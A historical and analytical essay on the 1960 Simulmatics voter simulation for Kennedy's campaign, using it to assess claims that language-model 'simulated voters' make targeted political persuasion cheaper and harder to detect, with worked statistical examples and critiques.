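# The 1960 Simulmatics "People Machine" and whether simulated voters make targeted political persuasion cheaper and harder to detect

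## What a segment-targeted campaign has to do

The Simulmatics Corporation, an American company in business from 1959 to 1970, built a computer simulation of the United States electorate. Its founder, the advertising executive Edward L. Greenfield, called the program the People Machine. Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the company's researchers. They gathered election returns and opinion surveys going back to 1952, sorted voters into 480 types, and estimated how each type would respond to issues in John F. Kennedy's 1960 presidential campaign. The aim was to win the White House back for the Democratic Party, according to History News Network's *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*, an extract from an essay by the historian Jill Lepore.

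Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write prose, can now play the part of any such voter type and also write the message meant for it. This has led to claims that LLMs make political persuasion aimed at particular groups cheaper and harder to detect. Both claims are too broad, because a campaign consists of several separate jobs, and a program that does one of them for almost nothing may not help with the next.

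### Computers and advertising in the 1950s

Greenfield was a Democrat whose party lost the presidential elections of 1952 and 1956 to Dwight D. Eisenhower. According to *The Anti-Democratic Origins of Voter Prediction*, The New Republic's review of Lepore's book on the company, he watched CBS use a computer to forecast the result on election night in 1952 and became convinced that Democrats could use such a tool.

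The computer was a Univac, made by Remington Rand. According to IEEE-USA InSight, it compared the vote in each city or county that had reported with the vote expected there from past elections, then applied the same deviation to places that had not reported yet. Chinoy (2010), in *Battle of the Brains*, reconstructed the night from recordings and company papers. With about 3.4 million votes in, Univac's printout gave Eisenhower 438 electoral votes and the Democrat, Adlai Stevenson, 93. The final count was 442 to 89. But the polls had pointed to a close race, and according to the Computer History Museum's *Election Night 1952* (2024), news organisations had embarrassed themselves in 1948 by predicting a landslide for the losing candidate. The Univac team thought the figure too risky to release and altered the program to reduce the swing. Viewers got a forecast of 314 to 217 at about 10:30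 and 270 to 261 at about 11:30, and did not get a landslide forecast until shortly before midnight. "It was right. We were wrong," a Remington Rand representative said on air, as quoted by Bochannek (2012) in *Have you got a prediction for us, UNIVAC?*

Chinoy doubts the 8:30 time in the usual account, in which Univac predicted the result hours before any human did. The tally on screen did not pass three million until shortly before 9:15, and by then commentators were finding signs of Eisenhower's strength themselves. A more important limit on the precedent is that Univac extrapolated from ballots already cast. A campaign needs estimates while it can still act on them, and it needs answers to "what if" questions.

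The same election brought a large campaign of short television advertisements. The Museum of the Moving Image's *1952 Eisenhower VS. Stevenson* describes forty 20-second spots, the idea of the advertising executive Rosser Reeves, in which Eisenhower answered a question from an ordinary citizen. The campaign spent nearly $2 million to show them in twelve key states over three weeks in October. Endersby (2024) points out that an independent group, Citizens for Eisenhower, developed the first such spots, rather than the party or the candidate. Reeves wrote his spots without researching segments. According to PBS's *The 30 Second Candidate*, he based them on what the pollster George Gallup told him worried Americans most: corruption in Washington, the cost of living and the war in Korea.

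Stevenson thought the public would be shocked by "such contempt for their intelligence". He planned a series of eighteen half-hour speeches instead, which aired at 10:30 at night to an audience that mostly supported him already. Four years later, in *A New America*, his speech accepting the nomination, Stevenson (1956) attacked the idea that "you can merchandise candidates for high office like breakfast cereal". Others in his party shared his distaste. Spicer (2020), in *The People Machine*, writes that Democrats, as the party of organised labour, associated the new techniques with lost jobs and manipulation. But by 1956 Stevenson had made it a priority to hire a firm to handle his advertisements. Greenfield's consultancy also worked on that campaign and advised that "The Emphasis upon Complexity Should Be Minimized", but Stevenson would not simplify. He lost by 457 electoral votes to 73,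 according to the Reagan Library's *American Elections and Campaigns* (2022), and Greenfield began looking for something stronger than advice.

### Six steps, and one message that goes through them

A segment is a group of voters who share traits such as region, religion, sex and party. Persuading voters segment by segment takes six steps. In the invented example used here, a Senate candidate in a Midwestern state proposes to pay small hospitals to keep their maternity wards open.

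1. Collect data. The campaign assembles old polls on health care, election returns by county and the notes of its own canvassers.
2. Divide voters into segments. It sorts them by region, religion, income, sex and party. One group that comes out is rural Protestant women on lower incomes, which is close to a voter type that The New Republic quotes from the Simulmatics model.
3. Predict how each segment responds. Of these women, 41 per cent back the candidate now. How many would if the maternity wards became the main issue of the race? And how many suburban men, who would help to pay for the plan, would drift away?
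4. Write the messages. The letter to the rural women opens with a fifty-mile drive to the nearest ward. The suburban version opens with what the plan costs and how the state saves money elsewhere.
5. Deliver them. The campaign prints and posts the letters, buys time on local radio, or sends people to knock on doors.
6. Measure the result. It finds out whether women who got the letter became more likely to support the candidate than they would have been without it.

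Simulmatics did the first three. It used about 100,000 survey responses from the Gallup and Roper polling organisations, together with past election returns. *Election Simulation*, a 1965 academic article, lists what had made such work possible: the electronic computer, the archives of polls and election statistics, and the existing theory of how people vote. The article suggests that the result could change elections as much as earlier changes in transport and communication did. However, the model could not write letters or deliver them to voters.

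An LLM can help with the second step by proposing ways to divide people into groups. It can do the third by answering as a voter would, and it can do the fourth, which no computer could in 1960. In the fifth, it can hold a conversation with a voter, but somebody has to bring the voter to it first. The first and last steps need facts about real people. An LLM can sort and summarise what voters tell an interviewer, but if simulated voters also supply the answers, the campaign has only repeated the third step and hasn't measured anything about real voters.

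### Targeting, tailoring, and the difference between a forecast and an influence

Targeting is choosing which voters receive a message. Tailoring, a word people often use interchangeably with targeting, is changing what the message says to suit a segment or a person. The hospital letters do both. Eisenhower's spots were only targeted, because the campaign paid to air them in just twelve states, but a farmer and a steelworker in any of those states saw the same forty films. A chatbot on a campaign's website tailors without targeting if it adjusts its answers to whoever visits.

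Microtargeting also does both, for small segments or individuals, using personal data. The best-known case is Cambridge Analytica, a British firm that drew on the data of more than 80 million Facebook users for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* reports that Chris Wylie, who worked at the firm and later exposed it, compared the change to going from speaking in a public square to whispering in each voter's ear.

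Targeting and tailoring help a campaign for different reasons. Targeting saves money if some voters are not worth contacting because they have made up their minds or live where the result is not in doubt. It can do so even if one message suits everybody. Tailoring helps only if segments differ in what persuades them and the campaign guesses those differences correctly. The success of a targeted campaign is therefore not evidence that tailoring works.

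Predicting an opinion is also different from changing it. A model may correctly estimate that 41 per cent of rural Protestant women support the candidate and still be badly wrong about how many would change their minds after reading a letter. Old polls contain a good deal of information about where people stand, but they were taken before anyone had read the letter. A campaign that knows a segment cares about hospitals still does not know which of two letters about hospitals to send. Univac's suppressed forecast was within four electoral votes of Eisenhower's total, but nobody could have used it to work out how to win those votes.

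### How an experiment yields a persuasion effect

To learn whether the letter changed minds, the campaign has to know what would have happened without it. Comparing opinion before and after the letter does not show this, because two weeks of news may also have changed opinion. Comparing women who read the letter with women who threw it away does not show it either, because the readers were probably better disposed to begin with.

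A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Suppose the campaign has the addresses of 20,000 women in the segment. A computer randomly picks 10,000 of them to get the letter, and the others get nothing. Two weeks later interviewers ask all 20,000 how they intend to vote, and suppose they all answer. Apart from chance differences, the two groups have the same mix of ages, incomes and earlier opinions, and they have lived through the same news, so the letter is the only systematic difference between them. If 43 per cent of the first group and 41 per cent of the second name the candidate, the persuasion effect is 43 − 41 = 2 percentage points, which is an increase of about 5 per cent relative to the second group's 41.

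The standard error of the difference, which measures how far the difference would typically vary by chance, is √(0.43 × 0.57 / 10,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 10,000), or about 0.7 points. Two standard errors either side of the estimate gives a range from 0.6 to 3.4 points, so the letter probably had an effect. With only 1,000 women in each group, the standard error would be 2.2 points, too large to distinguish the same result from no effect.

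To test the tailoring, the campaign needs a third group, which gets a general letter about the hospital plan. Suppose 42.5 per cent of that group support the candidate. The tailored letter still has an effect of 2 points, but only half a point comes from the tailoring; the rest comes from getting any letter about hospitals. For a half-point gap to be two standard errors from zero, each group would need about 78,000 people, which may be more than the segment contains. I suspect simulated voters appeal to campaigns largely because real tests need groups this large.

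 A campaign can put a thousand wordings to a model in an afternoon, and it cannot run a thousand experiments of that size.

Winning an election is weak evidence that a campaign's ads worked. PBS judges that Eisenhower would have won easily without his. His campaign also bought airtime in states it had picked for their importance, so comparing those states with the others would not isolate the ads' effect.

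### Asking a language model to answer as a voter

An LLM is a program that estimates which word is likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. Schneier on Security's *Using AI for Political Polling* (2024) likens questioning such a model to analysing social media, except that a campaign can ask about topics nobody has posted about yet and can ask follow-up questions. To make a simulated voter, the campaign puts a description before a poll question, such as a Protestant woman of 52 on a low income who lives in a farming county and usually votes Republican. It then asks the model to choose from the options as this woman would. Repeating this several hundred times, with ages and incomes varied to match the segment, gives a percentage that looks just like a poll result. If the description draws on detailed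 data about one real person, the simulated voter is called a digital twin.

An LLM's percentage resembles a poll result only superficially, because it comes from patterns in text. Simulmatics worked from answers that real people had given interviewers, however old those answers were. Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who runs a laboratory at Princeton on humans and machines, told the New Statesman (2026) that how well such tools simulate people is still an open question. Tech Policy Press' *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* discusses guidelines that advise against using simulated focus groups to find out how people feel about a topic.

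### Cheaper, and less detectable

For the hospital campaign, an LLM could forecast every segment's response and draft a letter for each within the hour. Even Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, which says the product isn't a poll, acknowledges that some techniques reproduce headline survey results quickly and cheaply. But the LLM doesn't reduce the cost of getting voters to see the letters, or of interviewing thousands of women afterwards to measure the letters' effect. How much the campaign saves overall therefore depends on how much of its budget would have gone to forecasting and writing.

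Ease of detection also varies from step to step, and it depends on who is looking. Prediction happens in private and leaves no public trace, as was already true in 1960, when the Kennedy campaign publicly denied having used Simulmatics. Delivery can be more visible. Anyone with a television in the right state could watch Eisenhower's spots, and Stevenson could attack them by name. A letter sent to a few thousand women may never reach the opposing campaign, though any one of them can hand it to a reporter. Whether readers can tell that a machine wrote a message is separate from how many people see it. A campaign might disguise the authorship of a message that everybody sees, or put its name to one that nobody outside the segment reads.

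## How the 1960 simulation worked

A single opinion poll in the 1950s was far too small to describe the electorate type by type. *The American Voter*, the University of Michigan's study of the 1952 and 1956 elections, used about 2,000 interviews for each election, according to Janda's *Computer applications in political science* (1967). Divided evenly among 480 types, that is about four people per type. Simulmatics therefore combined archived polls that other organisations had carried out.

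Pool and Robert Abelson, a Yale psychologist, presented the method to other researchers in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961). Pool's book *Candidates, issues, and strategies* (1964) covered the 1960 election, and the revised edition by Pool, Popkin and Abelson (1965) added the 1964 election.

### From old polls to 480 types

According to Janda, the simulation's data came from about fifty national surveys from 1952 to 1958. The usual figure for the number of interviews is 100,000, or about 2,000 per survey, but Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018) gives 130,000. Both may be right, since The New Republic dates the lower figure to the spring of 1959, and the company had more than a year after that to add polls before the election.

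Pollsters had recorded facts about each person as well as opinions. The team defined each voter type as a combination of seven of these facts: region, city or country residence, religion, income, race, sex and party. Eugene Burdick, a novelist who knew the company's founders, printed the real list of types as an appendix to his novel *The 480*, according to (Roughly) Daily.

The list probably did not include every possible combination. Party had three values: Democrat (45 per cent of voters in 1960), Republican (31 per cent) and independent, which *Election Simulation* explains was how American pollsters classified everyone else. If religion also had three values, Protestant, Catholic and Jewish, the number of all combinations would be a multiple of nine, and 480 is not. The team presumably merged combinations that were too rare to list separately.

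*Election Simulation* mentions another way to draw the boundaries, called tree analysis, which James Morgan and John Sonquist proposed in 1963. A computer splits the respondents by whichever trait best separates their answers, then keeps splitting the resulting groups in the same way. The segments then come from the data and can differ from issue to issue. Simulmatics used the same 480 types for every issue, which made it easy to apply the model to a new one. However, some boundaries would be irrelevant to a given issue, and a relevant trait might not be among the seven.

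### Fifty-two issue clusters

Different polls rarely ask a question in the same words, so the team pooled their answers by treating similar questions as one and sorting them into 52 issue clusters. For example, a 1954 question about school desegregation and a 1957 question about a civil rights bill might both go into a civil rights cluster. The result was a table of 480 voter types by 52 clusters, or 24,960 cells. Each cell summarised how people of one type had answered the questions in one cluster.

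Pooling assumes that the questions in a cluster measure much the same attitude and that an answer from 1953 is still informative in 1960. *Election Simulation* offers some support for the second assumption. It notes that the level of responses changed over time, but that tests gave "some suggestion of linearity across voter-types". If the whole country becomes more favourable to foreign aid and the types keep their positions relative to one another, an old figure will understate support but still show which types favour it most.

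Even 100,000 interviews leave few people in many cells of a table this size. They give an average of 208 people per type, but no poll covered all 52 clusters. If a cluster came up in five of the fifty surveys, about 10,000 people would have answered, an average of 21 per cell. A percentage near 50 based on 21 people has a standard error of about 11 points. Types differ greatly in size, so many cells would have held fewer than 21 people.

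Political scientists now have a better way to handle cells with few respondents, called multilevel regression and poststratification, and some trace its history to the Simulmatics work. Researchers first use all the interviews to estimate how each trait is related to an opinion. The estimate for a small cell then draws on the answers of people with similar traits in other cells. Finally, they weight the cells by the number of such people in each state, as Simulmatics did.

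### From types to states

The winner of a state normally takes all its electoral votes, so Simulmatics needed an estimate for each state. But fifty polls of 2,000 people contain few interviews from any small state. Simulmatics therefore multiplied the estimate for each voter type by that type's share of the state's voters and added up the results.

Greenfield and Pool explained the purpose in a proposal that the historian Jill Lepore quotes in *How the Simulmatics Corporation Invented the Future*. At that stage they planned to use 1,000 subgroups. Their example was a strong civil rights speech in the Deep South. They expected to learn from the model what such a speech would mean to each subgroup, and they would know how many members of each subgroup lived in each state. They might then advise that the speech would lose 2 or 3 per cent of the vote in Southern states that the Democrats would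 carry anyway, but could gain half a per cent in a crucial Northern state. Half a per cent is a very small difference to estimate from cells with standard errors of several points. Chance errors in different cells partly cancel when the cells are added up, but errors that all the cells share, such as a general change in opinion since the polls, do not.

The method also requires people of the same type to behave alike whichever state they live in. Region was one of the seven traits, so the model could treat a Southern farmer differently from a Midwestern one. Within a region, however, a low-income rural Protestant woman got the same estimate in Ohio as in Kansas. Any predicted difference between those two states came from their different mixes of types.

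Simulmatics did not need to know how any particular farmer would vote if it had a good estimate for farmers like him. A life insurer can similarly price a policy without knowing which of its customers will die this year. *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a paper on simulating human behaviour, begins its history with John Graunt, who in 1662 used London's weekly death records to show that deaths follow regular patterns across a population, although nobody can predict when an individual will die.

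### The religious issue

The Kennedy campaign's main question to the company was about religion. Kennedy was a Catholic, and 25 per cent of Americans had told Gallup in 1958 that they would not vote for one, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2008). Chicago Boyz reports that the campaign asked, through the candidate's brother Robert F. Kennedy, whether it was better to play the matter down or address it openly. The company was asked similar questions about other issues, and *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023), a review that links the 480 types to present-day simulated voters, gives the example of a stronger position on civil rights.

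Janda writes that late in the summer of 1960, Pool and his colleagues simulated how the election would go if Kennedy confronted the religious issue directly. The computer, an IBM 704, applied one of several sets of calculations to each voter type. The calculations rested on the assumption that supporters of each party and members of each religious group "would be affected in certain ways".

The idea behind such rules is that religion matters most to people whose religion inclines them toward one candidate and whose party inclines them toward the other. In 1960, Protestant Democrats and Catholic Republicans faced this conflict, while Catholic Democrats and Protestant Republicans did not. Converse's *Religion and Politics* (1961) opens with an interview with a Catholic Republican who is "so confused this election year" and expects to "have to go against my church".

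From the polls, the team could learn how large each voter type was, how its members usually voted, and to some extent what they thought of a Catholic president, but not how many would switch parties because of Kennedy's religion. No major party had nominated a Catholic since Al Smith in 1928, so the surveys from 1952 to 1958 could not have recorded anyone switching for that reason. A lifelong Democrat who told Gallup in 1958 that he would never vote for a Catholic might still have voted for Kennedy two years later out of loyalty, and someone who told an interviewer he would accept a Catholic president might not have voted for him. The team therefore had to decide which types would switch and by how much. It also had to choose a starting point. *Election Simulation* points out that the equation for Protestant Republicans started from their vote in 1956, the year of Eisenhower's landslide,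 so it already favored Richard Nixon, Kennedy's Republican opponent, before religion was taken into account.

A simplified example with four voter types and invented numbers shows how much depends on these choices. Among 200 Protestant Democrats in the pooled polls, 160 (80 per cent) intended to vote Democratic. Pollsters asked 40 of the 200 whether they would refuse to vote for a Catholic, and ten (25 per cent) said yes. The modeller assumes that everyone who would refuse a Catholic deserts Kennedy, which leaves Kennedy with 80 × 0.75 = 60 per cent of this type. Only 10 per cent of Catholic Republicans usually vote Democratic, but the modeller guesses that 30 per cent of the rest will cross over, which gives Kennedy 10 + 0.30 × 90 = 37 per cent. The other two types have no conflict between religion and party, so their figures stay the same.

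| Voter type | Share of voters in state A | Share of voters in state B | Democratic vote before the rules | Democratic vote after the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Democrats | 35% | 20% | 80% | 60% |
| Protestant Republicans | 30% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Catholic Democrats | 20% | 35% | 80% | 80% |
| Catholic Republicans | 15% | 20% | 10% | 37% |
| Whole state A | | | 48.5% | 45.6% |
| Whole state B | | | 48.5% | 49.9% |

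For state A after the rules, the sum is 0.35 × 60 + 0.30 × 10 + 0.20 × 80 + 0.15 × 37 = 45.6. The two states start level, but the same rules lower Kennedy's total by about three points in one and raise it by 1.4 in the other. A campaign would pay for this kind of result because it suggests where discussing religion openly would help.

But if only half of the Protestant Democrats who say they would refuse a Catholic really do so, Kennedy keeps 70 per cent of the type instead of 60, and his vote in state A comes to 49.1 per cent, more than he started with. The advice for that state then reverses, and the modeller could not have determined from the polls which figure to use. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. The 25 per cent figure is based on 40 answers and has a standard error of nearly 7 points, enough to move the estimate for all of state A by almost 2 points.

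### The fit to the 1960 result

According to Janda, the simulated results correlated .82 with the actual vote for Kennedy. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predicted and actual figures rose and fell in exact proportion from state to state, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The square of .82 is .67, so the simulation accounted for about two thirds of the state-to-state variation in Kennedy's vote.

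The score was respectable for 1960. The team ran the simulation months before the vote, mostly from surveys at least two years old. This was an out-of-sample test because nobody could have adjusted the model to fit the result. Janda counts it among the earliest successes of computer simulation in social science.

The test probably did not cover the whole country, though. *Election Simulation* cites results from the book for 32 Northern states. If the .82 refers to the same group, it leaves out eighteen states, including all eleven of the former Confederacy, and does not measure the fit in the region where the proposal expected a civil rights speech to lose votes. Pool told the reviewer in a letter of February 1965 that giving more weight to states with more electoral votes would not have changed the fit substantially.

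Later writers appear to have sometimes misread the correlation as a rate of accuracy. *Mechanistic Models in Computational Social Science* (2015), for example, reports that the simulation predicted the outcome "with 82% accuracy". If ten points were added to Kennedy's predicted share in every state, the correlation would still be .82, but the model would have him winning states he lost badly. A 1960s simulation of the House of Representatives by Michael Shapiro and Cleo Cherryholmes has both kinds of score. It predicted individual members' votes correctly in 85 per cent of cases, and its estimates of how the House would split on some fifty bills correlated above .95 with the real splits. Shapiro and Cherryholmes could check their predictions against each member's recorded vote, but Simulmatics could not check its voter types this way because the ballot was secret.

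For comparison with the simulation, Time's *The Press Final Returns* reports that three of four national pollsters picked Kennedy by a narrow margin. Gallup came within 0.8 of a percentage point of the popular vote, while Elmo Roper had Nixon ahead by two points. The television networks' computers did much worse on election night, forecasting a Kennedy landslide. The Republican campaign manager, Len Hall, thought "we should put all these machines in the junkpile".

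Gallup's last poll was hard to beat on the national result, but it came at the very end of the campaign, and a national sample is too small to rank the states. The simulation ranked them fairly well in August, when a candidate could still change his plans. A better comparison would be a simple forecast, such as each state's vote in the last election or an average of the last few. States that lean Democratic in one election tend to do so in the next, and such a forecast needs no computer or voter types. Janda does not make this comparison, so the .82 does not show how much the 480 types added to what a well-informed party official already knew.

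### Why the fit says little about messages

Reviewers in the 1960s saw that a simulation could give the right results for uninformative reasons. In the section on politics in *Simulation*, an encyclopedia article by Newell, Simon and colleagues, Charles Hermann distinguishes several ways to check a model. One is to compare its outcomes with real events, and his example is the Simulmatics correlation. Others are to compare its inner workings with what they represent, or to test whether the same hypotheses hold in the model and in the world. He imagines a simulation that picks each election's winner at random. If the odds were set correctly, it would reproduce how often each party wins over enough elections, but a student who used it might conclude that campaigns make no difference.

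The four-type example has the same weakness. Under the harsher rule, Kennedy gets 45.6 per cent in state A and 49.9 in state B. Under the milder rule, he gets 49.1 and 51.9. He does better in state B both times because it has more Catholics and fewer Protestant Democrats. A correlation across states depends on such differences, so it would be high under either rule, even though the religious issue hurts Kennedy in state A under the harsher rule and helps him there under the milder one. The .82 correlation is good evidence that the team had the mix of voters about right, and some evidence that religion moved votes in the direction it assumed. It is weak evidence for the specific switching rates, because an overestimate of Kennedy's losses among Protestants can cancel an overestimate of his gains among Catholics.

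Surveys of voters after the election give better evidence on this point. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Survey Research Center at Michigan found that 40 per cent of Democratic Protestants who regularly attended church voted against Kennedy. He won about 80 per cent of Catholics. Both figures are consistent with the direction of the simulation's rules, but neither measures how many voters switched because of Kennedy's religion. Some of those Protestants would have voted Republican anyway, as many Democrats had done for Eisenhower. Converse came closer to measuring switching by using repeated interviews with the same people, which let him compare each voter's choice in 1960 with that person's past choices. His estimates appeared in August 1961, too late for the campaign to use.

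Even perfect switching rates would not have measured how voters respond to a message. The model had no data on how they respond to a candidate who discusses his religion openly, and the election could not supply any, because Kennedy did not vary at random, from state to state, whether he discussed it. The returns could be used to check whether the predicted map resembled the real one, but not to find out what the map would have been if he had avoided the subject.

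A good average fit can also hide errors in the states that decide an election. The Carnegie Endowment notes that many of the Protestant votes Kennedy lost were in Midwestern and prairie states he was not going to win anyway, so errors there would have done the campaign little harm. In 2016, by contrast, polling errors were most pronounced in a handful of Midwestern states, according to *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models*, and those states decided the election.

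Simulmatics reused essentially the same model for the 1964 contest between Lyndon Johnson and Barry Goldwater. The researchers had to adjust the equations and parameters to the new situation, and Janda considers this the exercise's real value. A computer cannot run a vague idea, so they had to spell out what they believed about voters. That is a good argument for simulation as a research tool, but it is less encouraging for a campaign, which would have bought a large data bank and still depended on the researchers' judgement for the crucial numbers. According to *Mind the Gaps*, Lepore's book found that many of the company's predictions were common sense that carried authority because it came from a machine.

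### Abelson's verdict on the issue clusters

Abelson, who helped build the model, gave the most damaging assessment of the project in his *Memorandum of Interest*, written for a 1978 conference on voting research. He and Pool had tried to define issue clusters that would apply to both the decade before 1960 and the decade after it. "In its broadest aspect," he wrote, "this attempt was an obvious failure."

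Abelson's main evidence was the Catholic issue. It was central to Kennedy's campaign and to the company's analysis, and it was almost entirely new, since Smith's candidacy in 1928 was too far back to matter. Abelson wrote that if the team had compiled its data bank in 1955, "absolutely no data" on the issue would have existed. Simulmatics was lucky to begin collecting data in 1959, shortly after pollsters had begun to ask about a Catholic president. Issues kept changing unexpectedly in later years. Abelson asked who in 1970 would have known that trust in government would be a major issue in 1976. Over the same six years, campus protest and racial unrest, which had seemed to dominate politics, all but vanished as issues.

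He had a second objection, which applies to any model that predicts votes from traits such as religion and region. These traits explain a great deal about how people vote, but most of what they explain stays the same from one election to the next. The outcome depends on people who desert their usual party or have none. As Abelson put it, "The unexplained variance decides elections." An insurer doesn't need to know which customers will die, because the overall death rate is much the same every year, but a campaign in a close election needs to know about the voters who don't behave as their type usually does.

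Abelson also doubted that a person's circumstances reveal much about what will persuade them. He cited research on court-ordered busing, which sent children to schools outside their neighbourhood to end segregation. Opposition to busing correlated with racial prejudice but not with whether a person's own children were affected. A table of voter types records such circumstances but may miss what an issue represents to a voter.

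Finally, he pointed out that researchers had thousands of answers to their own questions but almost no record of what voters had seen. To his knowledge, nobody kept a usable file of the slogans and appeals in candidates' television, radio and newspaper advertisements, or of which news stories had appeared on which dates. He proposed an archive of such material, because without one an analyst could see that opinion had changed but couldn't connect the change to what voters had seen.

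Pollsters had rough ways to judge whether a campaign event had affected voters, and Abelson had used some of them. If opinions on an issue suddenly became a better predictor of how people would vote, pollsters inferred that some event in the campaign was responsible. They also compared groups. After Jimmy Carter, the Democratic candidate, gave an interview to *Playboy* in 1976, women who called it a mistake were more likely to oppose him, but there was no such connection among men. The analysts concluded that the interview had mattered to women. Abelson found such inferences compelling in practice but admitted that they were "loosely reasoned", since the data seldom ruled out other explanations. He said that findings and theory from voting research guided him "only minimally" when he wrote a long memorandum to Carter about the danger of seeming "fuzzy on the issues".

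## What the campaign did with the reports, and what became of the company

Simulmatics wrote at least four reports for the Democrats in 1960. The first, on Black voters, went to the Democratic National Committee. Three more went to the Kennedy campaign.

Lepore explained the thinking behind the first report in an interview, Data & Society's *We Don't Want the Program* (2020). Franklin Roosevelt had won Black voters for the Democrats in the 1930s, but large numbers of them later voted for Eisenhower, who took a stronger position on civil rights than Stevenson did. Greenfield wanted to simulate the 1960 election with Black voters properly counted, then take the result to Stevenson, or whoever else won the nomination, as an argument for a firmer stand on civil rights. Lepore gives only the year of the study, but Greenfield must have conceived it before Kennedy accepted the nomination on 15 July,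 since he did not yet know who the candidate would be.

So the company knew what answer it wanted before it ran the program. The answer could still have been right, but the researchers also chose the rules for how each voter type would respond, so a client would have found it hard to tell whether a result came from the data or from the researchers' preferences. The data may also have been poor. Lepore says that George Gallup, whose surveys supplied much of the data bank, did not poll Black voters or ask white people about civil rights, because he did not want to lose the Southern newspapers that printed his column. She is describing the 1930s, and the later surveys did record race, but if the practice persisted at all, the data bank had the least data on Black voters, the subject of the first report.

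The Kennedy reports came in late summer. The firmest date is 25 August. Thomas Morgan, the journalist who first wrote about the reports, dated any influence on Kennedy's handling of religion from then. The Saturday Evening Post puts the company's help in the spring, perhaps because of the earlier study.

On religion, the company told Kennedy that "the net worst has been done". It argued that most Protestants who would refuse to vote for a Catholic had already deserted him, so talking about his faith would drive away few more. Bitter attacks on it would win him Catholics and others who resented open prejudice. Digital Trends' *The birth of big data* gives Jewish voters as an example of non-Catholics who might react this way. The company concluded that "it makes no sense to brush the religious issue under the rug", though the old surveys could not confirm that the worst was over.

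Both pieces of advice concerned what Kennedy should say to the whole country. The researchers predicted how each of the 480 voter types would respond to a single public position, then added up the gains and losses. They did not propose telling Protestant farmers one thing about the Catholic Church and Jewish shopkeepers another.

### What Kennedy had already learned in West Virginia

Kennedy decided to confront the issue of his religion in the spring, during the Democratic primary in West Virginia, on the advice of his pollster, Louis Harris. A report delivered on 25 August came too late to influence that decision, but it could have influenced his best-known effort to address the issue, when he took questions from Protestant ministers in Houston in September.

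Harris did not foresee the problem. Altschuler re-examined Harris's original polling reports in *The First Modern Presidential Campaign*. In June 1958 Harris surveyed 465 West Virginians, 31 per cent of whom felt that a candidate's religion mattered. He nevertheless concluded that Kennedy should under no condition refer to it. In January 1960 Kennedy led Hubert Humphrey by 54 per cent to 23 among 696 likely voters, although 19 per cent of those interviewed named Kennedy's religion as a point against him. Harris then divided the undecided voters in the same proportions as the decided ones, which gave Kennedy 67 per cent of Protestants.

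That rule assumes that undecided voters resemble the others, and here they probably did not. Seventy-two per cent of those polled knew who Kennedy was and only 30 per cent knew who Humphrey was, so an undecided Protestant was quite likely to have heard of Kennedy and to have doubts about a Catholic.

In April the Wisconsin primary made Kennedy's religion a national story, and a poll taken immediately after it put Humphrey 20 points ahead in West Virginia. Harris interviewed voters there almost continuously. Many opposed Kennedy because of his religion, and some believed that he would dig a tunnel under the ocean to the Vatican or make every child attend a Catholic school. Harris told Kennedy he would lose unless he dealt with the issue directly. Kennedy's father and his brother Robert objected, but the candidate agreed. He attacked bigotry in his speeches and answered Franklin Roosevelt Jr.'s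 questions about the Church in a half-hour television programme. Harris's daily polls moved steadily in Kennedy's favour, and Kennedy won by 61 per cent to 39.

When Harris interviewed voters again after the broadcast, many said they now intended to vote for Kennedy to show that West Virginians were not bigots. The campaign had therefore already seen this reaction against prejudice when Simulmatics predicted a similar one in August.

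Harris's evidence had limits. He compared opinion before and after the change of strategy, with no comparison group of voters who had missed it, and Humphrey had too little money to answer Kennedy's campaign. A Democratic primary in one state is also a poor guide to a general election in fifty. The simulation could in principle have helped with that problem, because it covered types of voter that were rare in West Virginia. Altschuler notes that many of Harris's samples were too small for reliable analysis of smaller groups, and that without computers he had to choose between speed and depth, and chose speed. According to Digital Trends, Simulmatics could answer a query in about 40 minutes once its staff had slowly transferred the old polls to punch cards. Its simulation gave more detail about segments of voters than Harris's polls did, but its information was less recent.

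Forecasts based on recent interviews could also be wrong. Altschuler compares Harris's last poll in each of Wisconsin's ten congressional districts with Kennedy's actual vote. The correlation is .89, somewhat higher than the .82 Simulmatics achieved across states, but Harris overstated Kennedy's vote by 3.7 points on average. In two districts he had Kennedy at 52 per cent, and Kennedy got 43.7 and 41.4. Harris predicted that Kennedy would carry eight or nine of the ten districts, and Kennedy carried six. The comparison with Simulmatics is loose because a primary is harder to forecast and Harris's figures are for districts rather than states.

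### How much the reports could have added

Kennedy's staff had been thinking about the Catholic vote for years. *A Guide to the Microfilm Edition of Presidential Campaigns* (Newman, 1987) lists a memorandum from the spring of 1956 in which Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen argued that the Democrats could not safely ignore it. The campaign attributed the memorandum to a Connecticut politician to deflect criticism. The staff also knew the historical research on Al Smith's defeat in 1928, which found that his Catholicism was not the only cause. By the general election, the campaign had an office just for the religious issue, run by James Wine, formerly of the National Council of Churches. The office answered up to a thousand letters a week, so the campaign had plenty of direct evidence about what worried people.

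The company has a stronger claim to have influenced Kennedy on civil rights, where he had more room to change his position. He had never been identified with the cause, and he had sided with the South on two key votes on the Civil Rights Act of 1957. But his supporters already knew that his reputation among Black voters needed repair, and Newman describes papers that record their efforts to improve it.

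John F. Kennedy's best-known gesture on civil rights came after a judge in Georgia sentenced Martin Luther King Jr. to four months' hard labour. Kennedy telephoned King's wife, and his brother Robert telephoned the judge. The calls are consistent with a general recommendation to be bolder on civil rights, but the brothers could not have got the idea for them from a table of old survey answers.

Lepore herself writes, in a passage quoted by Georgia's public broadcaster, GPB, that many of the recommendations were "fairly commonplace political wisdom among his close circle of advisers". Stephen Schlesinger, whose father Arthur worked for Kennedy, went further in a letter about Lepore's work, arguing that the team would have courted Black voters and faced the religious issue without the company's advice. He is not a neutral witness, but the West Virginia primary supports his claim about religion.

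The campaign's denial is much weaker evidence. After the story came out, Kennedy's press secretary told reporters, "We did not use the machine. Nor were the machine studies made for us." In *Creating a People Machine*, Krook instead writes that the campaign insisted it had not read the reports. A president-elect with a tiny majority had strong reason to make such denials, just as Greenfield had strong reason to claim credit. According to Chicago Boyz, Robert Kennedy himself had asked the company the question about religion, which is hard to reconcile with the press secretary's claim that the studies were not made for the campaign.

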